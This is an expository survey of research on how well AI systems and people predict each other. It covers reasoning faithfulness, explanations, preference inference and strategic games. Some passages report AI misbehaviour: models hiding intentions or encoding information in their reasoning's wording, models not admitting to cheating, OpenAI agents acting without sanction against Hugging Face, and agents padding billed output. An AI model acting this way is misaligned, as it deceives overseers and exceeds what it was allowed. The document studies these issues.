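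Researchers plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In the method described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours another option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches in which it does.

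How often a model acknowledges a hint in its reasoning depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who had tried only the harmful hints would have concluded that its reasoning was almost completely open. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that ordinary questions with no planted hints also produced reasoning that left out a systematic bias or covered a gap with an illogical step. Models trained to reason at length did better but still had the problem.

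The hint test can make a model look less faithful than it is, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and would change 10 per cent of its answers if asked again without a hint. About 33 of those 100 changes would land on the hinted option by chance. If 200 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 100 of them, the score is 50 per cent. Without the 33 chance switches, it is 100/167, or 60 per cent.

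A deeper objection is that an omission need not make the rest of the reasoning false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to consider arguments for option B, and those arguments might be why it chooses B. The written reasoning would then be accurate but incomplete. The omission matters less to someone checking the arguments than to the user with the market report, who needs to know whether her own comment led the model to its arguments.

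Hints test only for reasons that the model made up after settling on an answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways for written reasoning to be unfaithful. A model may need to produce the text to reach its answer, even though the words don't reflect its computation. Researchers look for this by altering or removing parts of the text and checking whether the answers get worse as expected. A model may also encode information in its exact choice of words. If rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning makes the answers worse, the wording probably carried information that a reader can't see.

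Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none of them had reported tests for all three problems. Their reported results are mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessors at deliberately controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model would probably need this ability in order to hide anything, but it won't necessarily use it that way. If developers penalise a model for what its reasoning says, it may learn to leave out a bad intention and still act on it.

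### Whether explanations help to predict the next answer

A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it leaves things out. OpenAI's agents carried out unsanctioned activity against Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman cite the company's later judgement that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would probably have caught this activity if the monitoring system had been running. A more systematic test of an explanation's usefulness is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next.

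Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 models. Each model read a description of a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and gave a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Another model then predicted the first model's judgement of a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. Most of the 7,000 pairs of cases came from real data on subjects such as health and income, and the two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details.

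The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy an explanation achieves. If predictions are right with probability *A*₀ without the explanation and *A*₁ with it, the score is (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀). An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent scores 10/30, or one third. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of explanations meant for users.

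Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would continue straight again.

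AI models made the predictions, so the results don't show that people would benefit as much. Older evidence on people is less encouraging. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) summarises a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that people considered models' explanations very convincing, but that how convincing an explanation seemed didn't correlate with how well it helped to predict the model's answers. Both findings can be true, because explanations may help on average even if readers can't tell which ones will help.

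An explanation can also be useful without giving the real cause. Wang (2026) makes this point about using AI to explain human decisions in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, and it applies equally to AI systems that explain their own. Suppose the market-report system bases its forecasts on the tone of news coverage but explains them by falling sales. Firms with falling sales usually get bad press, so a reader could use the explanation to predict most of the forecasts correctly, but would get it wrong for a firm with falling sales and flattering coverage. Mayne and colleagues tested prediction on pairs of similar cases, where an explanation that substitutes a related factor for the real cause works best.

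### How the layout affects what people notice

Users also read a system's written reasoning to check whether its answer is right, which requires spotting bad steps. The format of the reasoning may affect how well they can do this. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants recruited in university classes. For each format, GPT-5 wrote solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. The researchers kept only the problems it had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted a single mistake in some of the solutions.

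Each participant looked for mistakes in six solutions to the same problem, one in each format. Some solutions were sound and others contained a planted mistake. A false alarm means someone reported a mistake in a sound solution.

| Format | Chose it as favourite | False alarms | Found the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
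| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then applied | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, but people found far fewer mistakes with it than with plain steps. They also rated plain steps highest for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on them. Lim and colleagues report that participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, although it produced the most false alarms. Participants found 90.5 per cent of the planted mistakes in that format, so their judgement wasn't so bad.

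The false-alarm rates are weak evidence because no format had more than 50 judgements in this task, and some of those were of solutions with a planted mistake. Rates of 7.7 and 19.2 per cent would result from 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between 95.5 and 57.1 per cent in finding mistakes.

Two features of the study make its results hard to apply to ordinary use. Participants saw the same problem solved six times, so they could find a mistake by comparing solutions, whereas a user normally gets only one solution. The researchers also planted mistakes in the factual problems for only two of the formats, the template and the series of smaller problems, so those two were tested on a different mix of tasks. Still, a company that chose a format by asking users which they liked best could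 easily pick one that makes mistakes harder to find.

### What self-reports and internal evidence add

A system's account of itself might draw on information that outsiders don't have. Mayne and colleagues tested this by asking other models, some of them stronger, to explain a model's answers. The explainers had all given the same answer themselves. The model's own explanations were still more useful for predicting its next answers, so they seem to contain some knowledge of how it decides. But these models had nothing to gain from hiding how they judged a patient, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model will admit to cheating. Most of the models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute did not admit to it.

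Interpretability research looks for evidence in a model's internal workings, so it doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. Steyvers and colleagues used a very simple version of this method. They read the probabilities behind a model's answers, which separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people could from the text. They also cite research in which these probabilities were more accurate than the confidence the model stated when asked. Other work they cite found that a model's internal state can distinguish true statements from lies, which bears more directly on what a system believes. But a probability shows only how strongly the model favours an answer. It can be high for a popular misconception, and it doesn't show how the model reached the answer.

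Internal evidence will matter more if models come to rely less on written reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without written reasoning. When the model works this way, outsiders have no written steps to check to see how it reached its answer.

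## Checking what an AI system assumes about people

AI systems also act on assumptions about people. Suppose an agent has sorted a user's mail for a month, and she has approved every deletion it proposed. She may have read the proposals and agreed with them, or she may have stopped reading after the first week. The agent should become more cautious only if she stopped reading, but it can't tell from the approvals alone whether she did.

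A user can test a system's assumptions about people by asking it to predict what they will choose and comparing the predictions with what they do. Researchers have used this method to test assumptions about individuals' aims, how people reason, and how whole populations respond.

### Inferring aims from choices

To infer what someone wants from what she chooses, a system needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices. A common one is that people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer:

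P(*a*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*a*))

Here P(*a*) is the probability of choosing option *a*, *U*(*a*) is its utility to the person, and *β* describes how reliably she picks what she prefers. She chooses at random if *β* is 0, almost always takes the better option if it is large, and tends to take the worse one if it is negative. With two options, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(*β* × (*U*(A) − *U*(B))).

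Suppose a user picks A over B 73 per cent of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, which is roughly exp(1). So *β* times the difference in utility is about 1, but her choices don't show how large either factor is.

| If *β* is | then *U*(A) − *U*(B) is | and the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | prefers A and chooses fairly carefully |
| 0.2 | 5 | strongly prefers A but chooses carelessly |
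| −1 | −1 | prefers B and usually picks the wrong one |

Watching her make the same choice a thousand more times would only measure the 73 per cent more exactly.

The last row could describe a smoker who is trying to quit and accepts an offered cigarette 73 per cent of the time, even though she says she would prefer to refuse. The difference between the first two rows matters when a person takes more care over some choices than others. Suppose the user chooses flights carefully (*β* = 1) and lunches carelessly (*β* = 0.2), and picks her usual option 73 per cent of the time in both. Her preference about lunch is then five times as strong as her preference about flights, but a system that assumed the same *β* for both would treat them as equally strong.

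Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person's decision rule into a set of aims and a "planner", which turns the aims into actions and includes every bias and lapse. They prove that for any set of aims, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour the person shows. The same behaviour could come from someone who is perfectly rational and wants to do precisely what she does at each moment, someone who is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite, or someone who wants nothing.

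The limits that Bellot and colleagues found on predicting an AI become less severe as the observer sees it in more settings. The limit on inferring a person's aims remains even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, and so can predict her perfectly. An assistant needs to know her aims if it has to do better than she would, because it must know which of her habits to copy and which to correct.

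Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account, as scientists usually do when several theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the aims and the planner. By this measure, the odd accounts above are about as simple as any that fit. Reversing an account, so that the person has the opposite aims and acts against them, adds almost nothing to the program's length.

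The account most people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it must include the details of human error. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. This last part of the argument is informal, since a precise definition of "reasonable" would come close to solving the problem.

One reply is that modest assumptions about people narrow the range a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough. They note that people often agree about what someone wants and when she is making a mistake. Since the proof applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. In the example, assuming that *β* is positive eliminates the last row of the table, and assuming that it is between 0.5 and 2 puts A's advantage between 0.5 and 2.

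A choice where the aim is obvious can narrow the range further. Suppose the user picks a $20 refund over an otherwise identical $19 refund 73 per cent of the time. If she wants more money and takes as much care over this choice as over the one between A and B, then A is worth about a dollar more to her than B.

The formula itself can mislead because it treats mistakes as random, when many are systematic. Suppose someone keeps an app's default setting 95 per cent of the time because she never opens the menu. The odds are 19 to 1, so with *β* = 1 a system would infer that she prefers the default by about 2.9 units, nearly three times the advantage of A over B. More data would make the system more confident of this.

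Changing the default would help show whether a user wanted a setting or never looked at it. If she switches back, she probably wanted the old setting, and if she keeps the new one, she probably never looked. This test also relies on an assumption about people, but a mild one. Wang recommends such interventions for testing explanations of people's choices. An assistant built to account for its uncertainty about her aim could also ask her.

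### Written instructions or past choices

People can tell an assistant what they want, or let it learn from what they have chosen. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which works better. Adults in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then chose from 13 new pairs. Two agents, both using Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the new choices. One saw the earlier choices, and the other saw only the instructions. The agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, so participants had a financial reason to write good instructions. The analysis covered 267 people.

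| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude, with no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude, with the person's written instructions | 71% |
| Claude, with an AI-written description based on the 13 choices | 73% |
| Claude, with the 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The economic model uses the formula above, with a utility that accounts for how much each person dislikes risk. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so Claude's general assumptions about people added 15 points and the information about the individual added only 6 to 9. The general assumptions matter most for a new user.

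A score of 74 per cent may be closer to the maximum than it appears. If someone picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, even a system with her exact utilities could be right at most 73 per cent of the time, by always predicting A.

Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from the more difficult questions. Two choices from easy questions, which nearly everyone would answer the same way, raised accuracy only from 65 to 68 per cent. A system can learn about an individual from a choice only if other people might have chosen differently.

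Instructions fell short mainly because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. They wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude's descriptions of their choices ran to 1,546. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a very long layover she never thought to rule out.

Predictions were less accurate for people whose choices don't fit expected utility theory. Many people prefer a sure prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Under the theory, the preference should not change, because both probabilities are divided by four. The experiment could detect up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the accuracy of predictions from instructions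 and 2.6 points in the accuracy of predictions from choices.

Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. The agent with the choices did better for 46 per cent of people, the agent with the instructions did better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56 per cent of people picked the better agent, which is not significantly more than half. Always picking the agent with the choices would have been right for 62 per cent of them.

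This doesn't necessarily mean that people know themselves badly. The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 questions, so luck played a large part in which did better for each person. The participants' beliefs are clearer evidence of a mistake. Participants overestimated how much the agents differed, and those who picked the agent with the instructions expected it to do better, when on average it did worse.

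Models also differ in whether they give more weight to a person's written instructions or past behaviour. When the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. A user who switches models could therefore get different decisions from the same instructions and history.

Ellis and Huang treat a person's later choices as the correct answers, so an agent that reproduces her mistakes is scored as correct. This is reasonable for lotteries, where a taste for risk isn't an error. It would be less reasonable for the smoker, whose instructions may be a better guide to her aims than her record. The result therefore shows that past choices are slightly better for predicting what someone will choose, but not which source is better for finding out what she wants.

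### Expecting people to be too rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what models expect of human reasoning. They asked models to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems from a large collection of human choices between gambles. They compared the predictions with the real choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payout over many plays). For example, a 50 per cent chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so following the rule means choosing it over a certain $40, though many people would rather have the $40.

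When GPT-4o reasoned in writing first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3) also predicted that people would follow the rule more closely than they did. The most capable models generally overestimated people's rationality most.

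Written reasoning raised the correlation between predictions and real choices in all four models tested with and without it. But it increased the average squared error in three of them, because the models predicted that everybody would choose the same gamble. If 60 per cent of people choose A, a prediction of 100 per cent has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50 per cent has an error of 0.01. The researchers took only one reasoned answer per problem, after finding in a sample that repeated answers never varied.

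GPT-4o may have been projecting its own way of choosing onto people. When Liu and colleagues asked it to make the choices itself, its reasoned answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the expected-value rule, about the same as its predictions for people. When it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions assumed less rationality and came closer to what people do.

An AI system that predicts people's behaviour from its own will often be wrong. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet on the colour. People bet cautiously when six boxes were one colour and four the other, and they raised their bets as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1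 bet about 90 per cent of what they could, whatever the odds. If either model assumed that people bet the same way, it would greatly overestimate how much they risk when the odds are nearly even.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from what people choose to what they want. In an earlier psychology experiment, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular sweet. For example, giving up three other sweets for it is stronger evidence than giving up one. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97, and both were close to what one would infer by assuming the chooser is mostly rational. People also expect others to be more rational than they are. A user may therefore find an AI's account of a colleague's motives convincing because she would make the same mistake.

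A system that overestimates people's rationality becomes overconfident about what they want. Suppose a sweet is equally likely to be worth 3 or 1 to someone, and she chooses it over a bag worth 2. By the formula, this choice multiplies the odds that the sweet is worth 3 by exp(*β*). After five such choices, a system that assumes *β* = 1 multiplies the odds by exp(5), or 148, and assigns a 99 per cent probability to the value of 3. If her true *β* is 0.2, the odds should rise only by a factor of exp(1), or 2.7, and the probability to 73 per cent.

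The models Liu and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and evidence about newer ones is indirect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave many models experiments psychologists designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, while in tasks about beliefs they often gave the rational answer. The study tested the models' own answers, not their predictions about people. But if newer models still predict that people will answer as the models do, those predictions may now be fairly accurate about people's tastes and still overestimate how well people reason from evidence.

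### Guessing what other people will guess

In the number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds, a player who expects the others to average 50 should guess about 33. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess about 22, and so on down to 0. These are the steps of the level-k model, so a guess is a clue to how many steps a player expects the others to take.

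In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models play 16 versions of the guessing game taken from published experiments, 50 times each. They told each model who its opponents were, such as first-year economics students. They conclude that models consider their opponents more sophisticated than human players do, because the models usually guessed lower than people did.

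But a guess below the human average isn't necessarily a mistake, because the winning number is also below the average. If 17 students guess *m* on average and the fraction is *p*, an eighteenth player should guess 17*pm*/(18 − *p*), which accounts for her own guess's effect on the average. The table compares this best reply with the models' average guesses in two versions of the game.

| | Half the average | Two thirds of the average |
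|---|---|---|
| Students' average guess | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| Best reply to it | 13.1 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Llama 4 Maverick clearly overrated the students in both versions. When the target was two thirds of the average, all five models guessed below the best reply, though the two GPT models were close to it. When the target was half the average, the GPT models guessed too high, as if they had underrated the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right. So the evidence that models in general overrate their opponents is weaker than the comparison with human averages suggests.

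The instructions make the guesses harder to interpret because they described each model as belonging to the same group as its opponents, with the same skills and education. A model that took this literally would try to imitate a student instead of trying to win. Models also made mistakes unrelated to their opponents. When only two people play, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the safest guess against any opponent. Yet the models' average guesses against a single economics student were between 19 and 26.

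The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. When the target was two thirds of the average guess, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.5 on average against people with high scores on a test of careful thinking, and 27.9 against people with low scores. A description of the opponents can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, so an inaccurate one could do harm.

More recent models have also played against recorded human guesses. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best model won 17 per cent of sessions. An average player in a group of seven or more would win less often. However, the share of wins doesn't show whether the models lost by overrating people or by underrating them.

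In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt as they learn about an opponent. In one game, which closely resembles the accept-or-check game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, for 150 rounds. The people and models all played the employee against a computer program that tried to predict their choices, and GPT-5 did about as well as the people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than the people and adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent. These opponents were algorithms with a fixed depth of reasoning, so the results show that GPT-5 can adapt but not that it reads people accurately.

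An AI system can do better against an opponent without understanding that opponent better. Models other than GPT-5 earned more when Sohail and colleagues told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the moves better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted them worse than chance and still raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4. Its payoff may have risen because making a prediction led it to change its choice more often, which made it harder to anticipate.

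Some models hardly adapt. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested small models from the older Qwen 2.5 family in a game where four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared pot. People start by contributing about half their money and give less as they see others hold back. The models' contributions stayed level or rose. A company that tested a cooperative scheme on such models would overestimate how well people would keep cooperating.

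### Simulating whole populations

Companies and researchers also use language models as substitute survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for many invented people. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), researchers gave models detailed information about particular people, but the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated twins was only about 0.2.

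These results are compatible because one is about averages and the other about individuals. Suppose an advertisement raises support for a law from 50 to 55 per cent. In a large sample, individual differences largely cancel out, so a model that interprets the advertisement correctly can predict the 5-point rise. But knowing whether a particular person saw the advertisement barely helps predict whether she supports the law, because the correlation between the two is 0.05. If a model predicted the average effect of every advertisement exactly, its predictions would have a correlation of 1 with the results across experiments. Across the individuals in this experiment, the correlation would be 0.05 unless the model had other information about them.

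A high correlation across experiments also doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. If a model predicted twice the real effect every time, the correlation would still be 1. An advertiser could use the model to pick the best of ten advertisements, but could easily overpay for it by relying on the predicted effect.

A simulation can also get the average right while getting the differences between people wrong. Suppose half of people give nothing to a stranger and half give 50 tokens. A simulation in which everybody gives 25 has the right average, but a charity using it to estimate how many people give less than 10 would conclude that nobody does, when in fact half do.

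Huang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They tested models on data from economic games and personality surveys, and scored predictions of individuals' answers separately from predictions of the overall distribution. General-purpose models predicted the average more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but their predictions varied too little from person to person. The specialised models kept more of the variety but often did worse at predicting individuals. One of them was Centaur, a version of Llama trained on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments. Training on more varied behaviour improved both kinds of prediction, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other.

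Good predictions for individuals, put together, make a poor simulated population because they are far too uniform. If a system's information has a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, its best guesses should vary only a fifth as much as the real answers do, because most of the variation is unpredictable. To simulate a population, a model has to add realistic variation back, which makes its prediction for each individual worse. A user therefore needs to decide in advance whether to predict what one customer will do or estimate how many customers will do something.

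### Results the model has already seen

A model can also predict an experiment correctly because its training data contained the result. Suppose a model has memorised half the results in a collection where positive and negative effects balance out, and predicts no effect for the rest. Its predictions would correlate at about 0.71 with the real effects, even though it couldn't predict the result of a new experiment.

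The best way to rule out memory is to test a model on results that were not public when developers trained it. Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on unpublished studies and found a correlation of 0.90 between predicted and actual effects, so memory cannot explain their main result. Rewording a familiar experiment is a weaker check. Li and colleagues changed the descriptions and payoffs of their psychological tests, and Alekseenko and colleagues reformulated the well-known number-guessing game. A model may still recognise that game and recall how people usually play it.

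A model can reasonably draw on relevant earlier results to predict an experiment, as a human expert would. But its success on published experiments may overstate how well it will predict the effects of a new rule. Those effects haven't been published, and people may adapt to the rule in ways that no earlier experiment measured. An institution that wants to use a model to simulate respondents could have it predict the results of the next few pilot schemes before they begin, then check whether its predictions are more accurate than a simple forecast, such as the average effect of past schemes.

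## Predicting how an interaction will turn out

When two sides misread each other, their mistakes can cancel out, make each other worse or have no effect. Which of these happens depends largely on what the two sides want from each other, so knowing the mistakes isn't enough to predict the outcome. Partners with the same aim mostly need to guess each other's next move, while enemies need to agree on who would win a fight to avoid one.

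### When both sides want the same thing

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) describes a person and an AI agent who have to put out a fire. They need a hydrant and a fire extinguisher, and each can fetch one. They can see each other move but cannot talk. The hydrant is the tool nearest to the person. If the AI expects her to go for the nearest tool no matter what the AI does, it will take the long route to the extinguisher. But if she would adjust to its movements, the AI can do better by heading for the hydrant and leaving the extinguisher to her.

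Suppose the AI is 2 steps from the hydrant and 8 from the extinguisher, while the person is 3 steps from the hydrant and 4 from the extinguisher. If the AI fetches the extinguisher, the job takes 8 steps. If it heads for the hydrant and she notices at once, the job takes 4. If she doesn't notice, she reaches the hydrant after 3 steps, finds it taken, and walks 6 more to the extinguisher, which makes 9. Heading for the hydrant is therefore faster on average if she has more than a 20 per cent chance of noticing.

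Yu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to model how a person guesses an AI's goal. The person starts with a probability for each goal and updates it according to how likely each step would be if the AI had that goal. If she thinks each step is 60 per cent likely for an AI going to the hydrant and 40 per cent likely for one going to the extinguisher, four such steps raise the probability of the hydrant from 50 to 84 per cent. If each step is instead 80 per cent likely for the hydrant and 20 per cent likely for the extinguisher, two steps raise it from 50 to 94 per cent.

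These likelihoods depend on how she expects an AI to move. The researchers assumed that people project, expecting an AI to move like a person who is ignoring everyone else. To find out how people move, they recorded 190 participants playing a simple grid game. A model trained on the recordings correctly predicted 79 per cent of the moves of people whose games were not in the training data, compared with 45 per cent under the assumption that everyone takes the shortest path.

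In the next experiment, 300 people watched a player take four to eight steps and guessed which goal the player was heading for. When the AI simply pursued its goal, they were right 55 to 60 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. They did significantly better when the researchers had trained the AI with an extra reward for moves that revealed its goal. They were most accurate when the researchers assumed in this training that people expect human-like movement.

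In one study, 400 people each played with one of five AI partners and earned a bonus when both players reached matching goals. The partner trained on the assumption that people would read its moves did best. In simulations, its advantage depended on whether that assumption was right. It scored 0.77 with a simulated person who read its moves, compared with 0.66 for an AI that assumed the person would ignore them, but 0.58 compared with 0.63 when the person ignored them. These figures imply that it is the better choice if more than about a third of partners read its moves.

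The simulations also show that testing an AI with a copy of itself can overestimate how well it will work with other partners. An AI trained with copies of itself scored 0.62 with another copy, but only 0.49 with a simulated person who ignored the AI and moved like the people in the recordings.

### When people choose among systems of unknown quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, recreated Akerlof's market with AI systems instead of cars. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin mark looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group, and nobody told the participants how many. A new set of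 ten appeared after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good system and stay with it. Each right answer earned 30 coins.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. This was partial disclosure, because participants could rule out any system with a low label but couldn't be sure that one with a high label was good. Another 30 participants, who faced nine bad systems and one good one, saw both the label and a rating of each system's training data, which together identified the good system with certainty.

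The researchers compared these choices with those of a rational person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and wants to earn as many coins as possible. They assumed, based on earlier studies, that she would be right 55 per cent of the time on her own. If six systems are bad and she can't tell which, a random pick is right 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 15 = 45 per cent of the time, so she should decide for herself. With labels, she can rule out four of the bad systems. Four of the remaining six are good, so a random pick is right 65 per cent of the time and she should always delegate.

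| Bad systems out of ten | AI right, no labels | AI right, with labels | She should delegate | People delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | always | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | only with labels | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | never | 33% |

The last column combines people with and without labels, because labels had no detectable effect on how often people delegated. People delegated less when more systems were bad, but they cut back far less than they should have. People without labels overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve significantly over the 30 decisions.

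Labels did help people pick better systems. They raised earnings by 36 coins per ten decisions when three systems were bad and by 24 when six were bad. The increase of 8 coins with nine bad systems could be due to chance. The rational benchmark implies increases of 39, 30 and 0, so it predicted the effect on earnings fairly well, although it was wrong about what people did. With six bad systems, people delegated about half their decisions with or without labels, and labels could make those decisions up to 20 percentage points more accurate. On average, this has about the same effect as what happens under the benchmark, where labels make everyone switch from their own judgement to a system that is right 10 points more often.

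Someone who checked only the earnings might therefore trust the benchmark to predict how many decisions go to bad systems, which it gets badly wrong. For example, with six bad systems and no labels, it implies that none do, but roughly three in ten did in the experiment.

Even the participants who could identify a good system with certainty delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 coins less than the roughly 810 they would have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or lingering distrust as possible reasons, but the experiment can't separate them. A forecaster who assumes that people will use a system once they know it is good will overestimate its use.

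Real markets differ from this one in several ways. The labels were always accurate, which would normally require somebody to verify them. Prices were fixed, so good sellers could not leave as they do in Akerlof's market. The systems also changed constantly, so reputations could not form. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, expect reputation to matter in markets for AI labour, because clients can revise their beliefs about an agent's quality based on its record. They also point out that an agent that charges by the amount of text it processes gains from writing longer answers than the client needs, a problem of hidden effort that the experiment left out.

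### When each side tries to outguess the other

In games of strategy, a false belief about an opponent can be harmless. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a number-guessing game in groups of three, with a £3 prize and a target of two thirds of the average. Each student played against two other students, and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average choice was 29 against students and 23 against chatbots, and the number who chose 0 rose from 3 to 11. Six of those 11 said the chatbots could reason their way to 0. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by also choosing 0, so that everyone would share the prize.

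Both chatbots chose 50. A student who chose 0, expecting a three-way tie, would have predicted winnings of £1, but she won the full £3. The average was 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any other number below 50 would also have won, so her mistake about the chatbots didn't reduce her winnings. She would have lost if one chatbot had chosen 20 and the other 50, because the target would then have been 15.6, which is closer to 20 than to 0.

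The students always faced human opponents first, so they may have chosen lower numbers against chatbots partly because they had more practice by then. In one session, the game against humans was the first task of any kind. Without that session, the difference in average choices shrinks from 6 points to 4 and could be due to chance.

AI systems may share the students' view that AI is more rational than people. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) describes an experiment that had language models play the same game and told them that they faced either people or other AI models. The models treated people as less rational. If a person guesses low because she expects an AI to be rational, and the AI guesses higher because it expects her not to be, she may well beat the AI. In a two-player game she certainly would, because the lower number always wins.

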